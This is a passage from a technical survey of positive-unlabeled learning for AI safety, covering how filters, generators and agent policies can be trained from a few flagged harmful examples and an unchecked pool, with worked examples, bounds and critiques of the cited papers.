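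Liu and colleagues' method discards every candidate that misses a flag and, from those left, picks the one that marks the fewest pool outputs. A perfect rule survives the first step because every flag is correct. Rules that miss much of the harm probably do not. A rule that misses 1% of harmful outputs has only a 1.8% chance of covering 400 random flags. The survivors therefore catch nearly all the harm. The one that marks the least of the pool can't mark many safe outputs, or the perfect rule would have marked fewer. Liu and colleagues express this by rewriting the error rate as

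error = (share of outputs marked) − π + 2π · (share of harm missed).

Among rules that miss almost no harmful examples, the one that marks the fewest examples as harmful has the lowest error. Because π is the same for every rule, the developer can identify this rule without knowing π.

About d/ε flags and d/ε pool outputs are enough for this method, and Mansouri and Ben-David proved that no method can succeed with many fewer flags in the worst case. Learning from full labels also takes about d/ε examples when a perfect rule exists, so learning without safe labels requires few extra examples here.

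The worst case assumes that almost every output is harmful, so rarer harm should require fewer flags. If 2% of outputs are harmful (π = 2%) and the developer tolerates errors on 0.2% of outputs, a rule may miss a tenth of the harm, so about 10d flags should eliminate the rules that miss more. The unlabeled pool still needs about 500d outputs. For a rule with 19 weighted features, d is 20, so the developer needs about 200 flags and 10,000 unlabeled outputs.

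These figures show how the requirements grow, but they are a poor guide to how much data to collect. One explicit version of the lower bound is (d − 1)/(32,000ε) flags, or about six when d is 101 and ε is 0.05%. A large neural network's VC dimension is at least roughly its number of weights, so the formulas would require billions of flags, although such networks often learn from far fewer examples.

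The method fails if no candidate rule is perfect. In the example, covering all 400 flags means blocking all of type B, including 4,000 safe outputs. False flags can cause a similar problem even if a perfect rule exists, because the developer would discard that rule for not covering them.

### When reviewers flag some harm more often

The same method works under feature-dependent flagging if a perfect rule exists and reviewers catch at least some of every kind of harm. Mansouri and Ben-David measure the bias by r, the smallest ratio between a region's share of the flags and its share of the harm. Random flagging gives an r of 1. If all outputs of types A and B are harmful, type B has five sixths of the harm but only half of the flags, so r is 0.6. The developer then needs about d/(rε) flags, or 1.7 times as many as under random flagging, but no extra outputs from the pool. Mansouri and Ben-David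 also proved a nearly matching lower bound.

Equivalently, r is the lowest propensity divided by the average. If reviewers caught one kind of harm a hundredth as often as the average, the developer would need 100 times as many flags. If they never caught it, r would be zero and no number of flags would guarantee success. However, r has to be above zero only where candidate rules disagree. If every candidate treats weapon instructions and poison recipes alike, flags on the weapon instructions are enough for both.

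If a perfect rule exists, as assumed here, every type is either entirely harmful or entirely harmless. Gerych and colleagues' assumption of no overlap implies the same. Biased flags are therefore no longer compatible with every value of π from 0.4% to 100%.

### When flagged outputs never occur in ordinary use

A red team can provoke outputs that no ordinary user would see. Mansouri and Ben-David treat this as a form of covariate shift, meaning that the flagged examples and the unlabeled pool come from different parts of the feature space. A rule that is perfect for ordinary use may be wrong about the red team's outputs, so a developer who requires a rule to catch every flagged example could reject it.

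To solve this, they divide the feature space into small boxes, drop every flag whose box contains no pool outputs, and then proceed as before. This requires a margin, a distance within which outputs have the same label. The pool must also contain outputs in most of the boxes where harm occurs, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten features scaled from 0 to 1 and a margin of 0.1, there are about 10¹⁵ boxes.

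Mansouri and Ben-David proved that, in the worst case, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features, even for a set of rules with a VC dimension of 1. The flags and pool outputs together must then number several thousand with ten features and more than 10³⁸ with 100. Real data may require far fewer. But the result is a reason to collect flags from ordinary use as well as from a red team, whose flags may provide little information about the outputs a filter will process.

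### When no rule is perfect

If every candidate rule makes mistakes, the developer can't discard one for missing a single flag and has to compare error rates. Comparing error rates takes more data, just as it takes many tosses to tell a slightly biased coin from a fair one. A developer who knows π and minimizes the uPU risk needs about d/ε² flags and as many pool outputs. With d at 20 and ε at 0.2%, that is 5 million of each. Mansouri and Ben-David proved that these numbers are nearly the minimum when half of all outputs are harmful. Fewer flags should again be enough when harm is rare, because the risk formula multiplies the flagged set's contribution by π.

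If the developer doesn't know π, even unlimited data may not be enough. Suppose that all outputs look alike and that either 2% or 98% of them are harmful. The flags and the pool look the same in both cases, so the developer has no evidence for choosing between marking everything and marking nothing. The right choice errs on 2% of outputs and the wrong one on 98%, or 49 times as many. Mansouri and Ben-David used this argument to show that, for any method, there is a case in which the error is at least

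max(π, 1 − π) / min(π, 1 − π)

times the best achievable error. Knowing the best achievable error would not help, because it is 2% in both cases.

The factor is tight. Mansouri and Ben-David also describe a method whose error, apart from sampling error, never exceeds the best achievable error multiplied by this factor. It picks the rule with the lowest value of

(share of the pool marked) + λ · (share of flags missed),

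with the weight λ set to 1.

For rare harm, this guarantee is nearly useless. The best filter in the example errs on 1% of outputs, so the guarantee allows an error of 49%, while a filter that blocks nothing errs on only 2%. The guarantee is better than 2% only if the best filter errs on no more than about 40 of the 100,000 outputs. The same factor of 49 multiplies the sampling error, and keeping the result below one percentage point would take roughly 400 million times d flags and as many pool outputs.

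In the example, the method does better than its guarantee but still performs poorly. Blocking types A and B scores 0.06, lower than the 0.51 for blocking type A alone, so the method blocks both. It therefore errs on 4% of outputs, twice the error rate of blocking nothing.

However, a developer who can rule out that 98% of outputs are harmful can avoid the factor of 49. Even a rough estimate of π gives a much better guarantee. If the developer sets λ to twice the estimate, the factor becomes the larger of (λ − π)/π and π/(λ − π). The table shows the result when the true π is 2%.

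| Estimate of π | Factor |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | No guarantee |
| 1.2% | 5 |
| 1.5% | 2 |
| 2% | 1 |
| 3% | 2 |
| 4% | 3 |
| 50% | 49 |

Setting λ to 1 is the same as guessing that half of all outputs are harmful, which explains the last row. In the example, the guarantee is better than blocking nothing only when the estimate of π is between 1.5% and 3%. This range is cautious, since uPU picks the best filter for any estimate between 1% and 5%.

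When flags are biased and no rule is perfect, Mansouri and Ben-David's guarantee includes an extra error term for the mismatch between the flagged outputs and the harmful ones, and more data does not shrink it. If type B had five sixths of the harm but half of the flags, and π were 6%, this term would be at least 16 percentage points, even for a developer who knew π exactly. By comparison, a rule that blocked nothing would be wrong on only 6% of outputs.

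A developer can avoid estimating π by choosing what share of the harm to catch. Liu and colleagues proved that this works under random flagging even if no rule is perfect. For a target of 90%, the developer picks the rule that marks the smallest share of the pool while covering about 90% of the flags. With enough data, that rule catches close to 90% of the harm, and its precision is close to the best possible for that target. In the example, a target of 50% leads to blocking only type A, while a target of 90% leads to blocking type B as well. The developer can't tell from the flags whether catching the extra harm is worth blocking 5,000 more outputs, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a good target is difficult.

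### When the pool differs from what the filter will see

A developer with a small log might add old test transcripts or synthetic conversations to the unlabeled pool. Lee and colleagues studied how much added data a learner can tolerate when a perfect rule exists and the flagged examples are a random sample of the harmful outputs in deployment. The simplest version of their condition requires that no kind of output be more than 1/σ times as common in deployment as in the pool. If half of the pool comes from deployment, σ is at least 1/2, whatever the other half contains.

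Liu and colleagues' method can fail on such a pool. If the perfect rule happens to mark many of the added transcripts, a worse rule that doesn't mark them can mark fewer pool outputs in total, even if it also marks safe outputs from deployment. Lee and colleagues therefore run the method repeatedly. In each round, they consider only the pool outputs that every earlier rule marked, and look for a rule that marks all the flagged outputs and as few of these pool outputs as possible. The final filter blocks an output only if every round's rule marks it. As long as the filter would still block many safe outputs in deployment, the pool must contain some outputs like them, and another round can stop the filter from blocking them.

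This takes about d/(εσ)² flags and as many pool outputs. With σ at 1/2 and ε at 0.2%, that is 1,000,000d, compared with 500d for a pool that matches deployment. Lee and colleagues leave open whether so much data is necessary. They proved that an amount proportional to 1/ε is enough under the additional condition that no output is much rarer in deployment than in the pool, but transcripts added to the pool could easily violate that condition.

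Finding the right rule can also take too long, even with enough data. The running time of Lee and colleagues' faster method grows as the number of features raised to a power that typically grows polynomially with 1/ε. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models*, reduced the power to roughly the logarithm of 1/ε for filters that block an output only when several weighted sums all pass their cut-offs. They also proved that no algorithm that uses only averages over the data (a "statistical query" algorithm) can do much better. Their method assumes that the pool's features follow independent bell curves, which is unlikely for features of text.

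### What labeled safe examples are worth

Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, asked when a pool is more useful than a set of labeled safe examples. They assumed random flagging and a known π, and compared upper limits on the error of each approach. The limit is lower with the pool when

π/√n₊ + 1/√nᵤ < (1 − π)/√n₋,

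where n₊ is the number of flags, nᵤ the size of the pool and n₋ the number of labeled safe examples.

With 400 flagged examples and an unlabeled pool of 100,000 outputs, of which a share π = 2% are harmful, the pool is more useful than labeled safe examples unless the developer has more than about 55,000 of them. A pool with so little harm is already close to a sample of safe outputs, so labels add little. If π were 50%, about 315 labeled safe examples would be enough to outperform the pool. An unlimited pool would raise the threshold to 960,000 at 2% but only to 400 at 50%, because the number of flags would still limit how precisely the developer could correct for the harmful outputs in the pool.

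Niu and colleagues report that experiments on artificial and benchmark data agreed well with the theory. But the formula treats the labeled safe examples as a random sample, so a few hundred labels chosen from type B could help much more than the formula predicts.

The comparison is also of little help in judging whether either approach is good enough. With 400 flags and a pool of 100,000, the limit on excess loss for the pool is about 1.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, even before accounting for the variety of candidate rules, while blocking nothing would give a total loss of 2 points.

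## Training a generator on a contaminated pool

A generator can avoid producing outputs whose safety is in doubt, whereas a filter has to classify every output it receives. In the 100,000-output example, a generator that produced only ordinary-looking (type C) outputs would be safe even if nobody could tell which ambiguous (type B) outputs were harmful. However, it would be of no use to the nurse asking about a drug dose.

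A model trained in the ordinary way imitates the pool, including the harmful behavior in it. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) gives an upper limit on such errors for a learner that sees demonstrations one at a time. The learner produces at most as many invalid outputs as there are invalid demonstrations, plus its "regret", the number of extra mistakes it makes compared with the best candidate rule. If 2% of the demonstrations are harmful, the guarantee allows 2% of the outputs to be harmful too.

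A model trained on a clean pool can still produce unsafe outputs, because it also writes things that appear in no training example. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (2018) studies a learner that is given only valid examples and must choose a model that fits them well and almost never produces anything invalid. Unlike in ordinary classification, the learner needs a way to check whether particular outputs are valid. In the worst case, the number of checks grows exponentially as the required fit gets closer. *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (2024) traces this exponential growth to cases where every candidate model overlaps very little with the data, so valid examples give little information about which model is safe.

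### Subtracting the flagged outputs

The pool's distribution f is a mixture of the harmful distribution h and the safe distribution g. A developer who wants a model of g can use the same subtraction as unbiased PU learning (uPU), applied to likelihoods. Let p(x) be the probability that the model produces output x. Ordinary training maximizes the average of log p(x) over the pool. The modified objective subtracts λ times the same average over the flagged set, which under random flagging is a sample from h:

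Σ f(x)·log p(x) − λ·Σ h(x)·log p(x) = Σ [f(x) − λ·h(x)]·log p(x).

Each output therefore has a weight of f(x) − λ·h(x). Substituting f = π·h + (1 − π)·g turns this weight into

(π − λ)·h(x) + (1 − π)·g(x).

If no weight is negative, the best model gives each output a probability proportional to its weight. The weights sum to 1 − λ, so the harmful share of the model's outputs is (π − λ)/(1 − λ). At λ = 0 the model reproduces the pool. At λ = π the harmful term disappears, so the model fits g alone.

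In the example, 2% of the pool is harmful, and the flags are split evenly between the overt outputs (type A) and type B.

| λ | Type A | Type B | Type C | Harmful share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 94.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 94.9% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 0% | 4.1% | 95.9% | 0% |
| 3% | No maximum | | | |

At λ = 3%, type A has a weight of 1% − 1.5% = −0.5%. The model can then raise the objective without limit by making type A ever rarer, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. This would do little damage if the model could set each type's probability separately. But in a neural network the same parameters also produce types B and C, so continually lowering type A's probability can ruin the model's ability to produce the other two.

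The last column of the table applies only if the model can distinguish harmful replies from safe ones within type B. If it can't, because nurses and poisoners receive the same text, the subtraction only makes type B replies rarer. At λ = 2%, a fifth of the model's type B outputs would still be harmful, which is about 0.8% of all its outputs.

The objective stops having a maximum once λ exceeds π_max, the largest harmful share that fits the data. This threshold is π itself only if some region of the pool is almost purely harmful. If only 60% of type A were harmful, π would be 1.2%, but the objective would have a maximum for λ up to 2%. At λ = 2%, the model would also lose safe content making up 0.8% of the pool, half of it in type A. A developer who raises λ until training breaks down will therefore find π_max at best.

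With real samples, the objective breaks down at a much smaller λ. In a single log of 100,000 outputs with 400 flags, each flagged output has a weight of 1/100,000 − λ/400, which turns negative once λ passes 0.4%. As with uPU, a flexible network can then memorize the 400 flagged texts and improve the objective without limit by making them less likely, while learning nothing about new harmful outputs.

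A developer can reach the same target without negative weights by first training a PU classifier and then weighting each pool output by its chance of being safe, as in Hammoudeh and Lowd's two-step method. The weights are 0% for type A, 80% for type B and 100% for type C. This objective always has a maximum, but it depends on accurate probabilities from the classifier.

Both approaches depend on the flags being a random sample of the harm. If all of type B were harmful, π would be 6%, but the flags could still be split evenly between types A and B. Setting λ to 2% would then remove type A, but 4.1% of the outputs would still be harmful type B. Removing type B as well would take a λ of 10%, far above the largest value for which the objective has a maximum.

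### Positive-unlabeled diffusion models

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation*, applied the subtraction to image generators. A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to training images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. A low prediction error, ℓ, on an image roughly means that the model gives that image a high likelihood.

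The simplest way to use flagged images would be to minimize ℓ on the pool and maximize it on the flagged set. But ℓ has no upper limit, so training could increase it forever and leave the network useless. Takahashi and colleagues instead treat e^(−ℓ) as the probability that an image is safe. The loss for an image treated as safe is then just ℓ, and the loss for a flagged image is

−log(1 − e^(−ℓ)).

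This loss is 2.35 when ℓ is 0.1, 0.46 when ℓ is 1 and 0.05 when ℓ is 3. Once the model predicts noise badly on a flagged image, predicting it even worse barely reduces the loss.

The full objective is

π·(flagged loss) + max{0, (average ℓ on the pool) − π·(average ℓ on the flagged set)}.

The second part estimates the loss on safe images. Its subtracted term can still grow without limit, so the method also needs the non-negative correction from nnPU, which raises this part whenever it falls below zero.

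For their experiments, the researchers split standard image collections into two categories and treated one, such as odd digits or pictures of animals, as "sensitive". Each pool had one sensitive image for every ten permitted ones, so about 9% of it was contaminated, while the method assumed 10%. The flagged set always had as many images as there were sensitive ones hidden in the pool, from 200 to 2,500. This ratio is more favorable to the method than the one in the example, which has 400 flags and 1,600 missed outputs.

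The experiments compared three ways of training. The first used no flags. The second used the flags but treated the whole pool as safe, and the third added the PU correction. A separate classifier measured the non-sensitive rate, which is the share of generated images in the permitted category. The table also gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much the generated images differ statistically from real permitted ones, so lower is better. The face models started from a pre-trained model, and the others were trained from scratch.

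| Permitted images | Rate, no flags | Rate, pool treated as safe | Rate, corrected | FID, no flags | FID, corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Even digits (MNIST) | 0.904 | 0.908 | 0.978 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Odd digits (MNIST) | 0.900 | 0.901 | 0.975 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| Vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.842 | 34.4 | 32.5 |
| Animals (CIFAR-10) | 0.917 | 0.918 | 0.967 | 34.4 | 39.6 |
| Vehicles (STL-10) | 0.824 | 0.822 | 0.944 | 122.8 | 120.6 |
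| Animals (STL-10) | 0.858 | 0.863 | 0.947 | 136.0 | 149.8 |
| Men's faces (CelebA) | 0.866 | 0.868 | 0.973 | 43.8 | 46.9 |
| Women's faces (CelebA) | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.942 | 30.5 | 39.1 |

Flags made almost no difference when training treated the whole pool as safe, because it pushed the model away from the flagged odd digits but also toward the 2,500 unflagged ones. With the correction, the share of odd digits fell from 9.6% to 2.2%, and some of that 2.2% may be classifier errors. The correction worked less well on CIFAR-10 vehicles, where the classifier still labeled about 16% of the images as animals.

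Takahashi and colleagues describe the method as working "without compromising image quality", which is too favorable. The distance rose in six of their ten comparisons, by more than two thirds for odd digits and by more than a quarter for women's faces. It fell in the other four, most clearly from 26.7 to 19.0 when they fine-tuned a pre-trained CIFAR-10 model to produce vehicles. They also did not test the obvious alternative of filtering the pool with a PU classifier and then training an ordinary generator on what remains.

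The best assumed π was sometimes well above the true one. For CIFAR-10 vehicles, both the non-sensitive rate and the image quality were best at an assumed share of 15% to 20%, about twice the true 9.1%. For animals, the rate was best at 20%, but image quality was best at or below the true share. The unmodified likelihood objective could have no maximum at such values, but the bounded loss and the correction keep training stable. A higher π then puts more weight on avoiding the flagged images. Because π controls the tradeoff between quality and safety, its best setting is a poor guide to how much harmful data the pool contains.

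These results also rely on the flagged images representing all the sensitive ones. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that if the flags covered only the digits 1, 3, 5 and 7, the model would still generate 9s. If it never generated the four flagged digits, 9s would make up about 2% of its output, assuming the odd digits were equally common in the pool. A developer could solve this by adding flagged 9s, but would first have to know that they were missing.

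In a smaller test, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to produce middle-aged men but never the actor Brad Pitt. The pool had 64 images of other men and 16 of Pitt, and the flagged set had 20 of Pitt. The non-sensitive rate was 0.80 without flags, 0.84 with the pool treated as safe and 0.99 with the correction. Training diverged with the nnPU version, so the researchers used Hammoudeh and Lowd's absolute-value version instead. Avoiding one face is easy because 20 pictures show most of what the model has to avoid.

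Earlier work had used related ideas for other purposes. *Generating Relevant Counter-Examples from a Positive Unlabeled Dataset for Image Classification* (2019) trained a generator to produce images like those in the pool that fall outside the labeled class, to give a classifier artificial negative examples. *Teaching a GAN What Not to Learn* (2020) also trained a generator on examples to avoid, but it needed a second set of examples known to be good. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (2025) likewise starts from a few samples known to be clean and a few known to be corrupted.

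A developer can also steer the model during generation without changing the model itself. Existing methods push each unfinished image away from the undesired ones, but Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, point out that these methods don't target an explicit distribution, so extra computation can't systematically reduce their bias. Their method defines a target distribution, with a setting for how strongly to avoid the undesired images. At each step, a PU classifier estimates how likely an unfinished image is to be undesired, using the reference images as positives and the model's own unfinished images as the pool. The developer doesn't need the original training data, which makes the method attractive for models trained by someone else.

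### Safe generation in the limit

The subtraction works if the developer knows π and the flags are a random sample of the harmful examples. In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) study what is possible without statistical assumptions, even with unlimited data. They build on a theory in which a "language" is any infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks a language K from a list known to the learner and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, so that every string eventually appears.

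In 1967 Mark Gold showed that for some lists, no learner can always work out which language is K. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that a learner can still always reach a point after which it produces only new strings from K. Generating such strings is easier than identifying K because the learner can keep to a subset of K, like the model that writes only type C outputs.

In the safe version, the adversary picks a target language K and a harmful language H, which may overlap. It reveals strings from both, each with a label that shows which language it came from. The learner must eventually produce only new strings that are in K but not in H, a set written K \ H. If K \ H is empty or finite, it must eventually report that it has nothing safe to produce. The strings from K play the part of the unlabeled pool, and those from H are the flagged set. (The paper calls examples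 from K "positive", the reverse of the usage here.)

A string that appears as a member of K may still be harmful, because the adversary can wait arbitrarily long before revealing that the string is also in H. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method fails here because it discards any candidate language that lacks a string already seen in K. The correct answer, K \ H, lacks every harmful string in K, so the method could discard it.

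Anastasopoulos and colleagues first show that identifying the safe language can be impossible. In their example the strings are whole numbers, including negative ones.

1. The adversary acts as if K contains every number and H contains zero and the positive even numbers. The safe language would then be the negative numbers and the positive odd ones.
2. If the learner never guesses this, it fails. If it does, the adversary reveals that −1 is harmful.
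3. The safe language now seems to start at −2 on the negative side. When the learner guesses that, the adversary reveals that −2 is harmful, and so on.

If this goes on forever, every negative number is harmful and only the positive odd numbers are safe, so the learner has been wrong infinitely often. A generator would succeed here by producing positive odd numbers, which are safe under every possibility on the list.

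Safe generation has its own difficulties. The paper's main argument is a reduction that uses a hypothetical safe generator to solve Gold's identification problem.

1. Take two candidate languages that both contain every string seen so far.
2. Run the safe generator with the first as K and the second as H. If it produces a string that is in the first but not the second, the first is not contained in the second. If it eventually finds nothing safe, the first is contained in the second.
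3. Use such comparisons to put smaller languages before the larger ones that contain them, and guess the first on the list.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that safe generation is impossible in general because identification is, but the last step of their proof has a gap. This step assumes that by some point the examples have ruled out all smaller candidates, and with infinitely many candidates there may be no such point. Suppose the candidates are the set of all whole numbers and, for each number, the set that lacks only that number. These sets are easy to order by size, but after any finite number of examples some number has not yet appeared, and the set without it still fits. If K contains every number, the learner can therefore keep guessing sets that are too small.

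The conclusion itself survives. The paper also gives a direct proof, in which the adversary makes it look as if safe strings exist when none do. The learner fails there because it never settles on reporting that nothing is safe. But safe generation can be impossible even when there are always safe strings left. Imagine an infinite list of cooking answers and an infinite list of chemistry answers, plus an infinite set of threats that belong to every candidate for H and to no candidate for K. The lists of candidates allow these possibilities:

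- For any number n, K may contain every chemistry answer but only the first n cooking answers, while H contains only the first n chemistry answers and the threats.
- K may contain every answer on both lists, while H contains all the chemistry answers and the threats.

The adversary starts with a small n. Once the first n cooking answers have appeared, the only new safe strings are later chemistry answers, so the learner has to produce one or fail. When it produces one, the adversary moves to a larger n. If this repeats forever, the second possibility is true, and the learner has produced harmful chemistry answers infinitely often when it could have given only cooking answers.

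### When safe generation is possible

Safe generation becomes possible if K \ H is infinite for every combination of candidates. The learner can then cautiously assume the smallest K and the largest H that fit the examples. Anything in that K but outside that H will eventually be safe. This strategy fails in the cooking example because the smallest K and the largest H may leave only finitely many cooking answers.

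Safe generation is also possible if K contains only finitely many harmful strings. The adversary must eventually reveal all of them, and after that any new string from K is safe. A third sufficient condition is that the learner can identify both K and H from the lists it receives and can test whether one language contains another. Without such a test, even a full description of both languages may not be enough, because no program can decide in every case whether K \ H is empty.

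Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that harm is easy to avoid when it is defined narrowly, for example as every string containing the word "bomb", while a very broad definition can make the task impossible. A narrow definition also leaves out more real harm, since banning one word would miss most instructions for making explosives.

### How closely the game resembles practice

The adversary's greatest advantage is that it can delay flags indefinitely, so the absence of a flag is never evidence of safety. Random flagging makes that absence informative, since even 30 harmful type C outputs would almost certainly have produced a flag. A developer whose flags are a random sample of the harm in the pool is therefore much better off than the learner in the game. But harm with a propensity of zero is never flagged, so for that harm the developer faces the same difficulty as the learner.

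Random order alone would not be enough. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) cites a 1988 result by Dana Angluin that identification is no easier when the examples are drawn at random from an unknown distribution than when an adversary orders them. PU methods also need the flagged examples to contain the same mix of harms as the pool.

In another respect, the game is too easy, because it guarantees that every harmful string eventually gets a flag. Reviewers in the example miss 80% of the harm and may never see some kinds of it. Without the guarantee, a learner can fail if K contains infinitely many harmful strings and none of them ever gets a flag, because it then cannot tell them from the safe ones. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Language Generation and Identification from Partial Enumeration*, study learners that see only part of a language.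 *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) finds that allowing errors at a vanishing rate lets a learner cover more of the language, but only if the adversary permanently withholds a large part of it. Both papers concern missing examples of K, but missing examples of H matter more for safety.

The game also requires errors to stop eventually, while a company may accept a low rate of harm. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) relaxes this rule for ordinary generation and shows that some collections of languages become learnable only when errors may continue forever at a limited rate. Other collections can't be learned at any error rate below 100%. Allowing a limited rate doesn't help in the cooking example either, because the adversary can wait until nearly all of the learner's outputs are chemistry answers before moving to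 a larger n, so nearly all of them turn out to be harmful.

Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, count a learner's total mistakes instead of asking when the last one occurs. With a finite list of N candidates, a learner can limit itself to log₂ N mistakes, or 19 for a million candidates. This bound is encouraging, but it again applies to generation without a harmful language. These later papers mention safe generation only as a variant of the original problem and don't test or extend the result.

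Success "in the limit" may also take far too long. In *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) study how many examples ordinary generation needs when the list of candidates is finite. For regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize, the upper bound is 2^(s^N) examples with a two-letter alphabet, where N is the number of candidates and s is the largest number of states any of them has. If each candidate has three states, the bound is about 134 million examples for three candidates and 2 × 10²⁴ for four. For context-free languages, which allow nested structures such as matching brackets, no program can compute an upper bound.

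More informative labels would help. Gold proved that a learner can identify any language on a countable list if every string is labeled as belonging or not, a result that Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use as their point of comparison in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*. To provide such labels, a developer would have to mark every output as safe or harmful, which is infeasible for a large pool. Even a few labels can help a lot, though. Butoi and Cotterell found that a learner sometimes needs exponentially fewer examples if it can ask a fixed number of questions about whether particular strings belong to the language.

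## Learning a policy from flagged and unlabeled behavior

An agent that controls a robot or works on a computer takes a series of actions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. A state is everything the agent can observe at one moment, such as a robot's position or the text of a session so far. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a record of states and actions from start to finish. Suppose a developer has a few trajectories flagged as unwanted and a larger pool of unchecked ones. The developer must train a policy from these records alone, because letting the agent experiment could cause the harm that training should prevent.

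The earlier methods compare distributions of outputs. Their counterpart here is the state-action distribution, which describes how often a policy takes each action in each state:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t).

The number γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count a little less, and the factor 1 − γ makes the total 1.

The simplest way to learn from records is behavior cloning, which trains a policy to predict the recorded action in each recorded state. A policy cloned from the pool copies the harmful behavior in it. Small errors also build up. An agent with a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step makes at least one in 18% of 200-step runs, and the mistake may put it in a state that no recorded trajectory contains, where it has no example to follow.

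### Finding the harmful step

A flag on a trajectory doesn't show which step was harmful, and most steps of a bad trajectory may be ordinary. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 trajectories from a coding agent, each with ten steps. In 100 of them, the agent deletes a file it should have kept, and every other step in the pool is ordinary. Reviewers have flagged 50 separate trajectories that each contain the same kind of deletion, but they haven't marked the step where it happens. Ignoring γ, the steps divide as follows.

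| Step | Share of flagged steps | Share of pool steps | Chance that its trajectory is bad |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deletion | 10% | 1% | 100% |
| Ordinary | 90% | 99% | 9% |

Deletions are ten times as common in the flagged trajectories as in the pool, while ordinary steps are about equally common in both, so a classifier can find the harmful step without step-level flags. However, π could now mean the harmful share of trajectories, which is 10%, or of steps, which is 1%. With trajectory-level flags, π should be 10%. Subtracting 1% of the flagged distribution from the pool would remove only a tenth of the deletions.

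The comparison can also give wrong results. If most of the flagged trajectories came from one customer, that customer's ordinary requests would look suspicious too. Some harm also comes from combining steps that are each routine, such as reading a password file and later posting to a public page. Including the session's history in the state would make the combination visible, but few sessions share a history, so the classifier would have to generalize from very few similar cases.

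### SafeDICE

*SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applies the mixture decomposition to state-action distributions. It assumes that a safe policy and an unsafe policy produced the pool, and that the flagged trajectories came from the unsafe one. It subtracts the unsafe policy's share from the pool and imitates what remains. Training a policy to be as different as possible from the flagged behavior is unstable, for the same reason that subtracting likelihoods in a generator is. Let d_N be the flagged distribution and d_U the pool's.

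1. Train a discriminator to separate flagged steps from pool steps. With enough data, its score is c = d_N / (d_N + d_U), so 1/c − 1 equals d_U / d_N.
2. Set π to the smallest value of 1/c − 1 found in the pool.
3. Give each step the ratio (1 − π·d_N/d_U) / (1 − π), which is its frequency under the safe policy divided by its frequency in the pool.
4. Adjust the ratios so that they describe behavior an agent could actually produce. An agent can visit a state only as often as its earlier actions lead there.
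5. Clone the pool, using the adjusted ratios as weights.

In the example, the smallest ratio is 1% / 10%, so π is 10%. Deletions get a weight of 0 and ordinary steps a weight of 1.01, and the policy learns from ordinary steps in both good and bad trajectories. Step 4 would change nothing if the distributions were exact, but it matters with real samples. Jang and colleagues found that results on a simulated walking task got worse without it.

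Step 2 estimates π_max, the largest harmful share that fits the data, so it relies on irreducibility. Jang and colleagues prove that the estimation error is small if some step is much rarer under the safe policy than under the unsafe one. They bound the error by ε/(1 + ε) when the ratio of the step's safe frequency to its unsafe frequency is at most ε. The proof contains a sign mistake and the correct bound is ε, but the estimation error still vanishes as ε approaches zero.

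The total error can be small even when the policy loses a useful behavior. Suppose deletions also make up 0.1% of the steps in safe trajectories, so ε is 1%. If 10% of trajectories are bad, the estimate of π is 10.9%, which is close enough. If only 0.1% are bad, the estimate is 1.1%, which is eleven times too high. SafeDICE would then give every deletion a weight of zero, although ten in eleven were legitimate. The policy would never delete a file, yet the total error would be only about 0.1% because deletions are rare.

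Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on simulated robots that incur a cost when they break a rule, for example by entering a hazard or moving a joint too fast. The learner never saw the costs. The last three columns give the share of test runs that exceeded the cost limit. The final column is for COptiDICE, a method that received the true rewards and costs.

| Task | Flagged | Pool | Plain cloning | SafeDICE | COptiDICE |
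|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cartpole | 80 | 5,000 | 48% | 34% | 6% |
| Walker | 10 | 2,000 | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| Quadruped | 50 | 2,000 | 38% | 24% | 16% |
| Goal | 50 | 2,000 | 38% | 21% | 32% |
| Button | 50 | 2,000 | 49% | 30% | 58% |

Ten flagged trajectories were enough to eliminate violations on Walker, but they were far easier to recognize than a trajectory with a single bad deletion. Their average cost was 378, compared with 56 for the safe ones, so the agent was breaking the rules during much of each trajectory. SafeDICE also did better than the alternatives on Walker when the unsafe share of the pool ranged from 20% to 80%. In a small grid world, it avoided two unsafe routes even though the flagged set and the pool contained them in different proportions. This result is encouraging for cases where flagging is biased, but the only evidence for it is one set of diagrams.

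### Learning from successes instead

Four years earlier, *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) had used PU learning for the opposite task of imitating successful demonstrations, which served as the positive examples. The agent practiced in a simulator, and its own attempts formed the unlabeled pool. The standard method trains a discriminator to treat every attempt as a failure. As the agent improves, its attempts resemble the demonstrations, and the discriminator starts to separate the two by irrelevant details such as lighting. Xu and Denil replaced the discriminator's loss with nnPU. On a task in which a simulated arm lifts an object, the agent then came close to expert performance and learned faster than with the standard method.

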